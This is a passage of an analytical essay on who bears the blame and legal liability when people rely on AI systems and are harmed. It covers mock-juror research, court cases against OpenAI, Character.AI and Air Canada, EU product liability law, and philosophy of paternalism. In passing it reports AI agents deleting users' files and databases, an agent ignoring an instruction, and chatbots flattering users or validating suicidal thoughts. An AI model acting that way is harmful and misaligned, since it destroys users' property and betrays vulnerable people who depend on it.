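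More detailed warnings are not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with a language model's help. Marking uncertainty word by word made them agree with the model more often, apparently without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty in the relationships between parts of an answer made them less likely to click links or search the web, possibly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

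Some evidence favours disclaimers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* describes the research as inconclusive but cites a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. A warning that tells people what to do next, such as call a doctor about chest pain, may well work better than a reminder that AI can be wrong.

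### How outsiders divide the blame

A warning that does little to change a user's behaviour can still give other people a reason to blame the user. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in two of four fictional lawsuits, each over a loss of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan posts fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to make her husband pay a ransom.
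- **Weight-loss plan.** A man receives an AI-written diet from a friend, who also suggests fasting, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes the records of a neighbour's shop on the same server.

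The researchers taught participants to count an action as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and such harm was foreseeable. Participants then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that built and deployed the AI system, the user and the system itself. Next, the researchers told them that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the 100 per cent again among the other three.

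Of the 190 participants who passed attention checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Participants were more likely to fault the system when it had clearly contributed to the harm. They assigned it some fault in about 40 per cent of answers about the manuscript and 37 per cent about the deleted data, but in 16 per cent about the kidnapping and 10 per cent about the diet.

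That left 97 answers in which the AI system's share had to go to someone else. One participant's answer about the leaked manuscript shows why it is hard to decide where the blame went:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| If the company had taken the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
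| If all three shares had grown in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |

If all the AI system's fault had gone to the company, the company's share would have been 55 per cent. The participant gave it 47 per cent, and of the other 8 percentage points, 6 went to the user and 2 to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Fault leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers (73 per cent).

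But the participant may have kept the three parties' shares in the same proportions. Without the AI system, the original shares add up to 85 per cent, and dividing each by 0.85 gives the participant's second answer almost exactly. By this stricter measure, no blame leaked in this participant's answer, but it did in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 per cent. The researchers left out two answers that gave the AI system all the fault, because the other shares were zero and could not be scaled up.

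The higher figure is more useful for working out who would pay, since even a proportional increase in the victim's fault can reduce their compensation. But it assumes that the company should bear the AI system's fault, which is a moral and legal judgement. The lower figure is better evidence that people came to judge the victim or user more harshly relative to the company. Another participant who began with the same four numbers ended with 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company's share fell even though there was more fault to distribute among the three.

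Participants could see their earlier answers, so faulty memory does not explain such changes, though some participants may have reconsidered the case for other reasons. They worked alone and had at least a bachelor's degree, whereas real jurors deliberate together and have more varied educations.

In all four cases the victim and the user are different people, so the experiment bears only indirectly on users who harm themselves. Because a user who is also the victim both chose the tool and failed to take precautions, a juror might blame that person more than someone who was only the user or only the victim. Or the juror might feel that the loss was punishment enough.

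The diet and the deleted data are the closest comparisons, because the victims' own choices contributed to their losses. The dieter knew he had a kidney condition and ignored the AI system's warning to see a doctor before starting its plan. In the second division, participants gave him an average of 64 per cent of the fault, although the researchers had written the case to suggest about 50. One participant gave him all the fault and noted that the AI system had recommended seeing a doctor. The shop owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, received an average of 41 per cent.

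Everyone who judged the diet case read about the warning, so the experiment does not show how much blame the warning added. If warnings do add blame, a disclaimer makes the user look more at fault while, judging by the label experiments, leaving reliance nearly unchanged.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao et al., 2026) asked 815 Americans to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. On average, participants appear to have ranked the user as most responsible. However, the cases ranged from a student copying a wrong homework answer to someone running a deliberate misinformation campaign, so the average combines reliance with misuse. Describing AI in more human terms made little difference to the rankings.

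The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to place too much responsibility on the nearest human operator. The operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Someone who loses files because of their own AI agent may also be told that they should have backed them up.

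The metaphor applies only if the blame is excessive. A user who gave an agent full access without having a backup had real control over the risk, and more than a user whose agent ignored an instruction. People can also blame the user without excusing the company. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

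### Why harmed users might stay silent

Users may not report a harm because they have not noticed it, blame themselves, feel embarrassed, fear discipline, have nowhere to report it or think the loss is too small to pursue. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

Among the possible reasons people don't report harm, not noticing it has the best experimental support. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, up to a third of people accepted dangerous reassurance as accurate. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who searched for a product with a language model were more satisfied, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Satisfied users have no reason to complain. But these studies test whether people recognise a wrong answer, not whether they later connect a loss to it. The translator who overpaid her tax, for example, might doubt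 the chatbot's next answer without ever rechecking the one that led her to overpay.

The argument that self-blame keeps users quiet is mostly inference. It requires that other people blame users, that users come to share or expect this judgement, and that they say less as a result. The experiments on blame support only the first step, and they tested how people judge strangers' misfortunes. People often judge their own mistakes more kindly, or loudly blame the product. Jason Lemkin, for example, publicly criticised Replit within hours of losing his database.

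A fairly simple experiment could test the remaining steps. Participants would use an AI assistant that makes a mistake and costs them part of their payment. Half would see a warning beforehand, and everyone could fill in a short problem report afterwards. If the warned participants blamed themselves more and reported the mistake less often, the case that self-blame discourages reporting would be much stronger. The researchers would need to repay everyone at the end.

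Embarrassment depends on who is watching, so people can fear looking foolish even when they do not feel at fault. The evidence for embarrassment is anecdotal, such as the harsh replies to Craig's post about his deleted files. Young people who do not tell anyone they asked a chatbot for mental health advice may be embarrassed, or they may want privacy. Anonymous reporting would help people who are embarrassed, but it might do little for those who think the harm is not worth reporting because it was their own fault.

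Fear of discipline gives people a reason to hide their AI use, and Li and colleagues suspected this was true of workers and students. Court records contain clear examples of concealment, such as Steven Schwartz's in *Mata*, but they do not show how common it is.

The mock-juror experiment incidentally produced a small measurement of hidden AI use. Nguyen and colleagues had banned participants from using AI, but rejected 9 of the 212 who finished (about 4 per cent) because automated checks and written answers showed signs of it. The checks may have missed some AI users and wrongly flagged other participants. Participants were also doing paid online work, where the worst penalty was probably a rejected submission, so the figure is weak evidence of how common hidden AI use is in offices or universities.

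It is harder to show that fear of discipline suppresses reports of harm. The most relevant evidence is the survey in which most physicians said that legal protection would make them more likely to report incidents. This supports fear as a motive for not reporting in a profession with serious legal risks. A freelancer working alone has no employer to fear, though fear of an angry client might have much the same effect.

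The lack of places to report harm is better documented, but its effect is uncertain. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers had no channel for reporting harm. However, the poll they cite suggests that most consumers take a problem with a product to the seller. Many harmed users may therefore be missing from the databases even though they complained to a company, because their complaints were never made public.

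The size of the loss probably also affects whether people report it, though the evidence is indirect. Doctors report a larger share of serious drug reactions than of reactions in general. A user who has lost $20 would reasonably hesitate to spend an hour documenting it, especially if a report brings no refund. This reason not to report would remain even if reporting carried no shame or risk.

Which reason matters most depends on the kind of harm. Suppose wrong answers cost 1,000 users money, but only 100 realise it and 10 file a report. Even without embarrassment or fear, at most 100 would report it, so at least 900 cases would stay hidden. If an agent deletes 1,000 users' files, perhaps 950 will notice. If only 10 of them report it, almost all the missing reports are from people who noticed but stayed silent. A safe and easy reporting form would therefore help far more with deleted files,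 while wrong answers call for better ways to detect mistakes.

None of this establishes that users report less often than third parties do. A person depicted in a sexual deepfake may also be deeply embarrassed and struggle to find somewhere to complain. Self-blame and fear of discipline are the reasons for not reporting that apply most distinctively to users, because third parties usually haven't made a decision to use AI that they could regret or hide. The evidence for these two reasons is also among the weakest.

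## What the law says developers owe users who relied on AI

A user who is partly to blame for a loss can still have a claim against the company behind the AI system. Most of the relevant rules are much older than chatbots, and courts have only begun to apply them to AI. The best-known cases have produced a small award against an airline, some early rulings, a few settlements on undisclosed terms and many allegations untested in court.

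### What a harmed user must prove

As Nguyen and colleagues explain, an American negligence claim generally has five elements. The company must have owed the user a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care. The breach must have caused the harm, in the sense that the harm would not have happened without it. The breach and the harm must also be connected closely enough for the law to recognise, which usually means the harm was foreseeable. Finally, the user must have suffered a loss that the law compensates.

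The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide could easily prove his injury. To prove a breach, he might argue that a careful developer would have made ChatGPT ask why he wanted to replace chloride. Causation would be the hardest element to prove without a record of the conversation, because a jury might decide that he had misapplied a correct answer about chemistry.

Users' lawyers can more easily show that harm was foreseeable when a chatbot has collected a lot of information about the user. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises a suit against OpenAI by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI collected extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating them, and that the company failed to warn users that ChatGPT's human-like design encouraged them to use it in place of human support.

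A user can win a product liability claim without proving that the company was careless, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. In practice, a design claim can be close to a negligence claim, because many courts ask whether the company could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

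It is unclear how far these rules cover AI. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that an influential American summary of product liability law centers on "tangible personal property". Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared the charts to a compass. A chatbot that wrongly identifies a mushroom resembles both the guide and the charts.

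Users' lawyers have largely avoided this problem by suing over how chatbots are designed. The petition to coordinate the cases against OpenAI lists features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to affirm the user's emotions. According to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), American courts now ask whether particular features work like the components and safety mechanisms that product law already covers, rather than whether software is a product. This approach helps someone who became dependent on a chatbot more than someone who received one wrong answer about tax.

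AI agents raise a further difficulty because the user and the developer can each say they never told the agent to do what it did. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine an agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence about the people who built and used it. In Jason Lemkin's case, for example, Replit's use of one database for both testing and the finished app would be strong evidence about the agent's safeguards.

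### How the user's own fault affects compensation

A company can admit that it was partly at fault and still argue that the user was too. The effect depends on the rule that applies. Suppose a court values a user's loss at $100,000 and the company is responsible for whatever share of the fault is not the user's:

| Rule | User 40% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $60,000 | $40,000 |
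| Comparative fault with a 50% bar | $60,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

Pure comparative fault reduces compensation in proportion to the user's fault. California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, uses this rule. A 50 per cent bar also reduces compensation proportionally, but a user who is at least half at fault receives nothing. With damages of $100,000, a user who is 49 per cent at fault would receive $51,000, but one at 50 per cent would receive nothing. Some states deny compensation only when the user's share exceeds 50 per cent. Contributory negligence, which still applies in a few places such as Maryland and Virginia, gives nothing to a user who is even 1 per cent at fault.

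The mock jurors assigned the fictional dieter an average of 64 per cent of the fault. He would therefore recover $36,000 under the pure rule and nothing under the other two.

Other rules determine who pays when several companies are at fault. Suppose a user loses $100,000 and is 40 per cent at fault, while a small app company is 50 per cent at fault and the developer of the underlying model 10 per cent. The app company is bankrupt. If each company is liable only for its own share, the user gets $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect both companies' shares, $60,000, from the model's developer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims when a defendant is bankrupt, but it could make a developer pay mostly for another company's mistakes.

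A company may also argue that the user assumed the risk, meaning they knew about a particular danger and freely accepted it. This defence fits a programmer who gave an agent full access after reading a warning that it might delete files. It is much weaker against the man with bromide poisoning, who may have known that chatbots make mistakes but apparently did not know that he was eating a poison. Many American states now treat this kind of choice as part of comparative fault, so it reduces compensation instead of ending the claim.

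Misuse is a defence if the company could not reasonably have foreseen how someone would use its product. OpenAI's terms say that ChatGPT is not intended for treating health conditions, but the company would struggle to argue that health questions are unforeseeable after launching a version of ChatGPT for them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) cites that launch and quotes OpenAI's stated aim "to support, not replace, medical care".

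### Terms that tell users to check

If a company's terms tell users to verify answers, the company has evidence that it warned them. A clause in the terms limiting liability can also restrict what the company has to pay.

A court in the state of Georgia considered such a warning in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be inaccurate and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters was a third party, so the ruling does not decide what OpenAI owes a user who believes a wrong answer. If such a user sued, a court would probably treat ignoring the warning as evidence of the user's fault. The user could cite experiments suggesting that general warnings do little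 to reduce reliance, and argue that the company should have used a better warning or a safer design.

Limits on liability matter most for financial losses. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Courts often refuse to enforce such clauses against physically injured consumers. They are more willing to enforce them when a business has lost money or data, so if an AI agent erased a company's database, the company might recover little more than its subscription fees.

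### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case in which a customer relied on a chatbot and won. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

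British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him misleading information, that he reasonably relied on that information and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

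The tribunal also found that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website, and it did not reduce his damages for fault. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and it concerned a deployer rather than a developer. Air Canada was answering a customer's question about its own fares, and it could have checked the answer against a single policy. It is much harder to argue that OpenAI has a duty to get every country's tax rules right for anyone who asks. Moffatt was also unusually well prepared, because he had kept a screenshot of the answer.

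### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, Sewell began using the app at 14, when it was rated for ages 12 and over, and became dependent on its characters within a couple of months. He died by suicide in February 2024.

The companies asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). On 21 May 2025, the court allowed most of the claims to continue. It did not rule on whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim.

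Judge Anne Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also accepted that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Character.AI had argued that software is not a tangible good, but the court rejected that defence, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The distinction between design and ideas leaves it unclear whether a claim over bad advice would count as a product claim. A user who followed a chatbot's dangerous diet advice could argue that the missing safeguards were a design defect, while the company could argue that the diet was an idea.

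The companies also relied on the US First Amendment right to free speech. Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, because the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". If a later court decides that chatbot output is speech, many claims about what chatbots write could become much harder to win.

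Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Conway found these allegations enough to support claims that Google supplied a defective component and knowingly assisted the other company's wrongdoing. A company can therefore face claims from users who never dealt with it directly.

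Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one could give plaintiffs "false hope". No jury decided Garcia's claims. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to a "mediated settlement in principle", Dawn reported. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which said the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

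The settlement is not a finding that Character.AI or Google was at fault. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would be expensive and damaging to its reputation, or because it wants to keep internal documents private.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged the company had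 weakened its rules on such conversations before Adam died.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years. OpenAI also raised the defences of misuse and breach of its terms. Under those terms, users under 18 needed a parent's consent, and users were not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

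OpenAI can present the 100 referrals to a jury as evidence of reasonable care, but the Raines can argue that a system that had detected the danger 100 times should have ended the conversations or alerted someone. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could also help either side, because they suggest another cause of his death but also show that he was vulnerable. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, which they often treat as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

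In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. At a hearing in July, lawyers for the users said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift also reported that the litigation could last for years. By October lawyers were preparing to add more cases, and OpenAI's liability for Adam's death was still to be resolved by trial or settlement.

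Courts have also ruled against OpenAI on issues other than liability. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" in a related case, while deciding whether to pause or dismiss it because of similar state court proceedings.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still debating. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

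A chatbot already on sale may fall under either directive, because the new one treats a substantially modified product as a new product. Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name, and courts will probably have to decide which replacements count as substantial modifications.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user who developed psychosis could therefore claim if a defect in the chatbot caused it. Someone who was distressed or had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, but had no recognised condition, probably could not.

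Destroyed or corrupted data also counts as damage, unless the data was used for professional purposes. The user who lost years of photographs when an agent erased a D: drive could have a claim under these rules, but Lemkin could not claim for his business records. Losing data that the user can restore from a backup at no cost does not normally count as damage.

Under the directive, a user's own fault can reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. The directive sets no percentage of fault at which a claim fails, so national courts will decide how much to deduct. A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability in its terms. However, a notice telling users to verify answers could still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, or help show that a user was at fault.

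Proving a claim should also become easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the user has shown to be likely. These rules would help a user who had deleted a conversation only if the developer still had a copy.

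Bad advice remains a difficult case in Europe too. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader injured by following a newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when the author had meant minutes. The court ruled that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong answer is only information, but a user could reply that software built to answer questions is defective if it gives dangerous answers.

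### Losses with no practical remedy

The translator who overpaid her tax by $600 and the tenant who gave up her $900 deposit would have little to gain from suing a chatbot's developer. If the tenant had a 30 per cent chance of recovering $900, her claim would be worth $270 on average, which may not cover an hour of a lawyer's time. A small-claims tribunal costs less, as Moffatt's case shows, but she would still have to prove that the developer owed her a duty. Many consumer terms also require individual arbitration and prohibit class actions, which are the usual way to make small claims worth pursuing.

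The law also protects people less against purely financial losses, however large, than against injuries. American and English courts generally do not allow negligence claims for financial loss alone, with exceptions such as the negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt*. The EU directive does not cover such losses either. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits in India, where the consumer protection law excludes commercial and economic loss from product liability and does not cover free services. A user of a free chatbot who lost money by following its advice might therefore have no claim. Kumar and colleagues think a wiped database could count as property damage, but they had seen no consumer cases about AI in Indian courts.

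Users have difficulty suing over gradual harm because they must identify an injury, connect it to a particular product and file before the legal deadline. A writer who can no longer draft a letter without help has probably not suffered an injury that the law recognises. A claim for psychiatric harm is more realistic. Kumar and colleagues describe the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, in which a jury found that features such as autoplay had harmed the mental health of a woman who had used the companies' platforms since childhood. The companies planned to appeal.

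Governments can sue over harms that individual users cannot afford to pursue. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it made unfounded safety claims about its products. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking as well as suicide and dangerous medical advice. The states may be able to change how OpenAI designs or advertises ChatGPT without proving what each user lost, but a victory would not necessarily compensate someone like the translator.

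### What lawsuits reveal and settlements hide

A lawsuit can put a private harm on the public record. Garcia's complaint alleges that Sewell's therapist did not know he was using Character.AI and blamed social media for his difficulties. If his mother had not sued, the chatbot might never have appeared in any record of his death. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment. *Winters Complaint*, which appears to concern the same man, alleges that he also lost his career, ministry and home, losses that a medical case report would probably leave out.

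Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knew. Chambers and Partners notes that a defendant may have to hand over evidence about its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments even if it eventually wins. A court may keep some of this evidence confidential, but users' complaints and doctors' reports cannot provide it.

The cases that reach court are a poor sample of the harm. Lawyers paid only if they win have good reason to choose severe injuries, sympathetic clients and well-preserved conversations. The number of suits also depends on how many cases a few organisations can handle. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October. A rise from 12 coordinated cases to 50 would not show that harm had quadrupled. Some cases also involve harm to someone other than the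 user, such as one of the original 12, which was brought on behalf of a woman whose son, a ChatGPT user, killed her.

A settlement usually stops the public record from growing. Because Garcia settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death or how to divide the fault, and evidence that a trial would have made public may stay private. Incident databases are left with her allegations instead of findings. If a company pays a user before any lawsuit and requires silence in return, there may be nothing for a database to record.

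Families may have good reasons to settle, including faster compensation and control over what strangers can read about their child. In Raine, OpenAI (2025) said that it submitted the chat transcripts under seal and that the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed.

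## Moral arguments about duties to users who harm themselves

A company can wrong a user even if no court would compensate them. The translator who overpaid her tax may have no legal claim worth pursuing, but the chatbot's developer may still have had a moral duty to her. The main argument that it had no such duty comes from a liberal tradition in philosophy, which holds that adults should be free to take risks with their own lives.

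### The case for leaving users alone

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Philosophers call this the harm principle. Others may warn, argue and plead, but the adult makes the decision. Mill thought people usually care more about their own welfare than officials do, and know more about their own circumstances. He also thought people develop judgement by using it.

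Later philosophers softened this ban on paternalism, the restriction of people's freedom for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* lists many existing paternalistic laws. Courts will not enforce a contract that sells someone into lifelong servitude, for example, and some rules stop a defendant from arguing that the injured person accepted the risk. According to *Mill versus Paternalism*, Dworkin concluded that such restrictions may be justified if they make people better able to lead a rationally ordered life.

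The American philosopher Joel Feinberg stayed closer to Mill. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he opposed legal paternalism, the doctrine that preventing harm to the person who acts is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he held it is never a good reason if the person's choice was voluntary enough. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg observes that people who harm themselves through "morals offences" such as prostitution have usually consented to the risk in advance.

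Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent full access to a computer because approving each command takes too long. The programmer has read a clear warning that the agent may delete files, has no backup, and decides that the time saved is worth the risk. If the agent then deletes a folder, the programmer suffers a loss, but on Feinberg's view nobody has wronged them. A developer that removed the full-access setting to prevent such losses would overrule a decision an adult was entitled to make.

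Protecting users also burdens people who need no protection. If a million people a year asked a chatbot for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and 100 of them were in danger of misusing the answer, a refusal would deny 999,900 people useful information. It might not protect many of the other 100, who could look the dose up elsewhere. Some of those refused would have no good alternative because they could not afford to see a professional. A warning would be less of a burden, but if it took five seconds to read, a million users would spend nearly 1,400 hours on it. Careful users may also pay higher prices so that developers can supervise or compensate careless ones.

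This argument is serious, but it applies less directly to companies because Mill and Feinberg were mostly concerned with what the state may force people to do. A company that removes a dangerous setting from its own product punishes nobody, so their arguments don't rule out that kind of caution.

Calling a user's loss purely self-regarding is also misleading, because the question is how the developer should behave, and to the developer the user is another person. If a company sells someone a faulty ladder, the customer's decision to climb it does not make the fall solely the customer's concern. The customer's consent to that particular risk could excuse the company, so the case against special duties is only as strong as the user's consent.

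### When reliance is voluntary enough

Feinberg's position is called "soft" because it allows society to prevent self-harming conduct only when that conduct is not substantially voluntary. He treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and thought a choice should be more voluntary when the possible harm is graver or harder to reverse. He imagined a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor considers harmful. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, refusing the request does not go against what the patient really wants. A patient who knows the danger and still wants the drug for pleasure is making a voluntary choice.

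By this standard, the man with bromide poisoning chose to change his diet but did not voluntarily accept the risk of poisoning, regardless of what ChatGPT told him.

A user's consent to relying on AI should count in the developer's favour only if the user is an informed, uncoerced adult and the product has not distorted their judgement. Being informed is harder than it looks. Most users know that AI systems make mistakes, but to accept a risk they also need some idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. OpenAI said it had found "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted files, but did not say how many users had given it full access, so even the careful programmer in the example had to guess at the risk.

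The argument against special duties assumes that adults can weigh the risks for themselves. Gaps in public records weaken this argument, because nobody outside the AI companies, and possibly nobody inside them, knows how often relying on AI injures users or costs them money.

Coercion is less common. An employee whose manager insists on an AI tool cannot easily refuse it, so the employer should bear more of the responsibility. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump because they cannot afford a doctor also has poor options, but the developer did not create them, and taking the chatbot away might make things worse. Mill himself did not apply the harm principle to children.

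Judging when a product has distorted its user's judgement is harder, because every good product increases its users' trust. The manic patient whom Shah and Morrin treated trusted ChatGPT partly because it had served him well for years, which was a sensible reason. Flattery also makes users more confident in a chatbot, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answers more accurate. One test is whether users would still rely on the system if they understood why they trusted it. A programmer who trusts an agent after a hundred successful tasks probably would, but someone who trusts a chatbot because it agrees with everything they write might not.

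### Four grounds for a duty

If consent is often incomplete, developers may owe users something, but that duty still needs a justification. Writers on the subject base it on the fact that companies invite users to rely on them, know more about the risk, and profit, and that users are vulnerable. These grounds can be tested on three users. The first is the programmer who was clearly warned. The second is a distressed man who talks to a chatbot for days and refuses his medication on its advice. The third is a lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations, although the court's rules require lawyers to check them.

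A company that encourages people to depend on its product gives them a reason to expect some care in return. This applies strongly to the distressed man if the company presents its chatbot as a source of support. It applies weakly to the programmer, because users were warned not to rely on the agent to protect their files. For the lawyer, it depends on the marketing. A vendor that promises "hallucination-free" citations, as LexisNexis reportedly did, encourages lawyers not to check them, and so owes them more than a vendor that tells them to read every case. The lawyer still has a duty to the court to check the citations, whatever the vendor promised.

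The developer's better knowledge mostly supports a duty to share it. Once the developer has told the programmer how often the agent deletes files, that advantage largely disappears. The developer has little advantage over the lawyer, who can find an invented citation in minutes. But even an accurate warning may not help the distressed man, who might decide that it applied to other people.

Vulnerability best explains why developers have duties to users who harm themselves. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we have special responsibilities to people whose interests are especially vulnerable to our actions. We usually trace the duties of parents and doctors to a promise or a role, but Goodin held that many such duties exist because one person depends heavily on another. On this view, how someone became vulnerable matters less than who can protect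 them now. When a user is alone with a chatbot, its developer may be the only party able to protect them.

But almost everyone is vulnerable to many people, and the man also has a family and perhaps a doctor. Goodin answers that responsibility depends on how much each party's actions affect the outcome. The developer's share of responsibility is therefore large while nobody else knows what is happening, and falls when a doctor takes over. The programmer could have avoided the loss with a backup. In the lawyer's case, the most vulnerable person is the client, who did not use the tool.

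Profit is the weakest of the four grounds on its own, since a shop that sells knives is not responsible for every cut. It matters more when a company earns money from the behaviour that causes the harm. Mill was unsure whether people should be free to make a living by encouraging others to gamble, because their advice is not disinterested. A service that earns more when a lonely user stays online for six hours has a similar interest, whereas a vendor does not earn more when a lawyer's citation is false.

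### Lange's argument that developers are fiduciaries

Lange (2026) combines most of these grounds in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, arguing that developers are fiduciaries for long-term users of AI assistants. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's interests and must not put its own interests first.

The argument begins with three features of the relationship between developers and users. Developers have discretionary control because they decide how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and can change any of this later. Users are vulnerable to those decisions because they cannot inspect the training or monitoring and can do little except adjust settings, withhold information or leave. Users also come to rely on the developer as they share personal details, customise the assistant and build habits around it.

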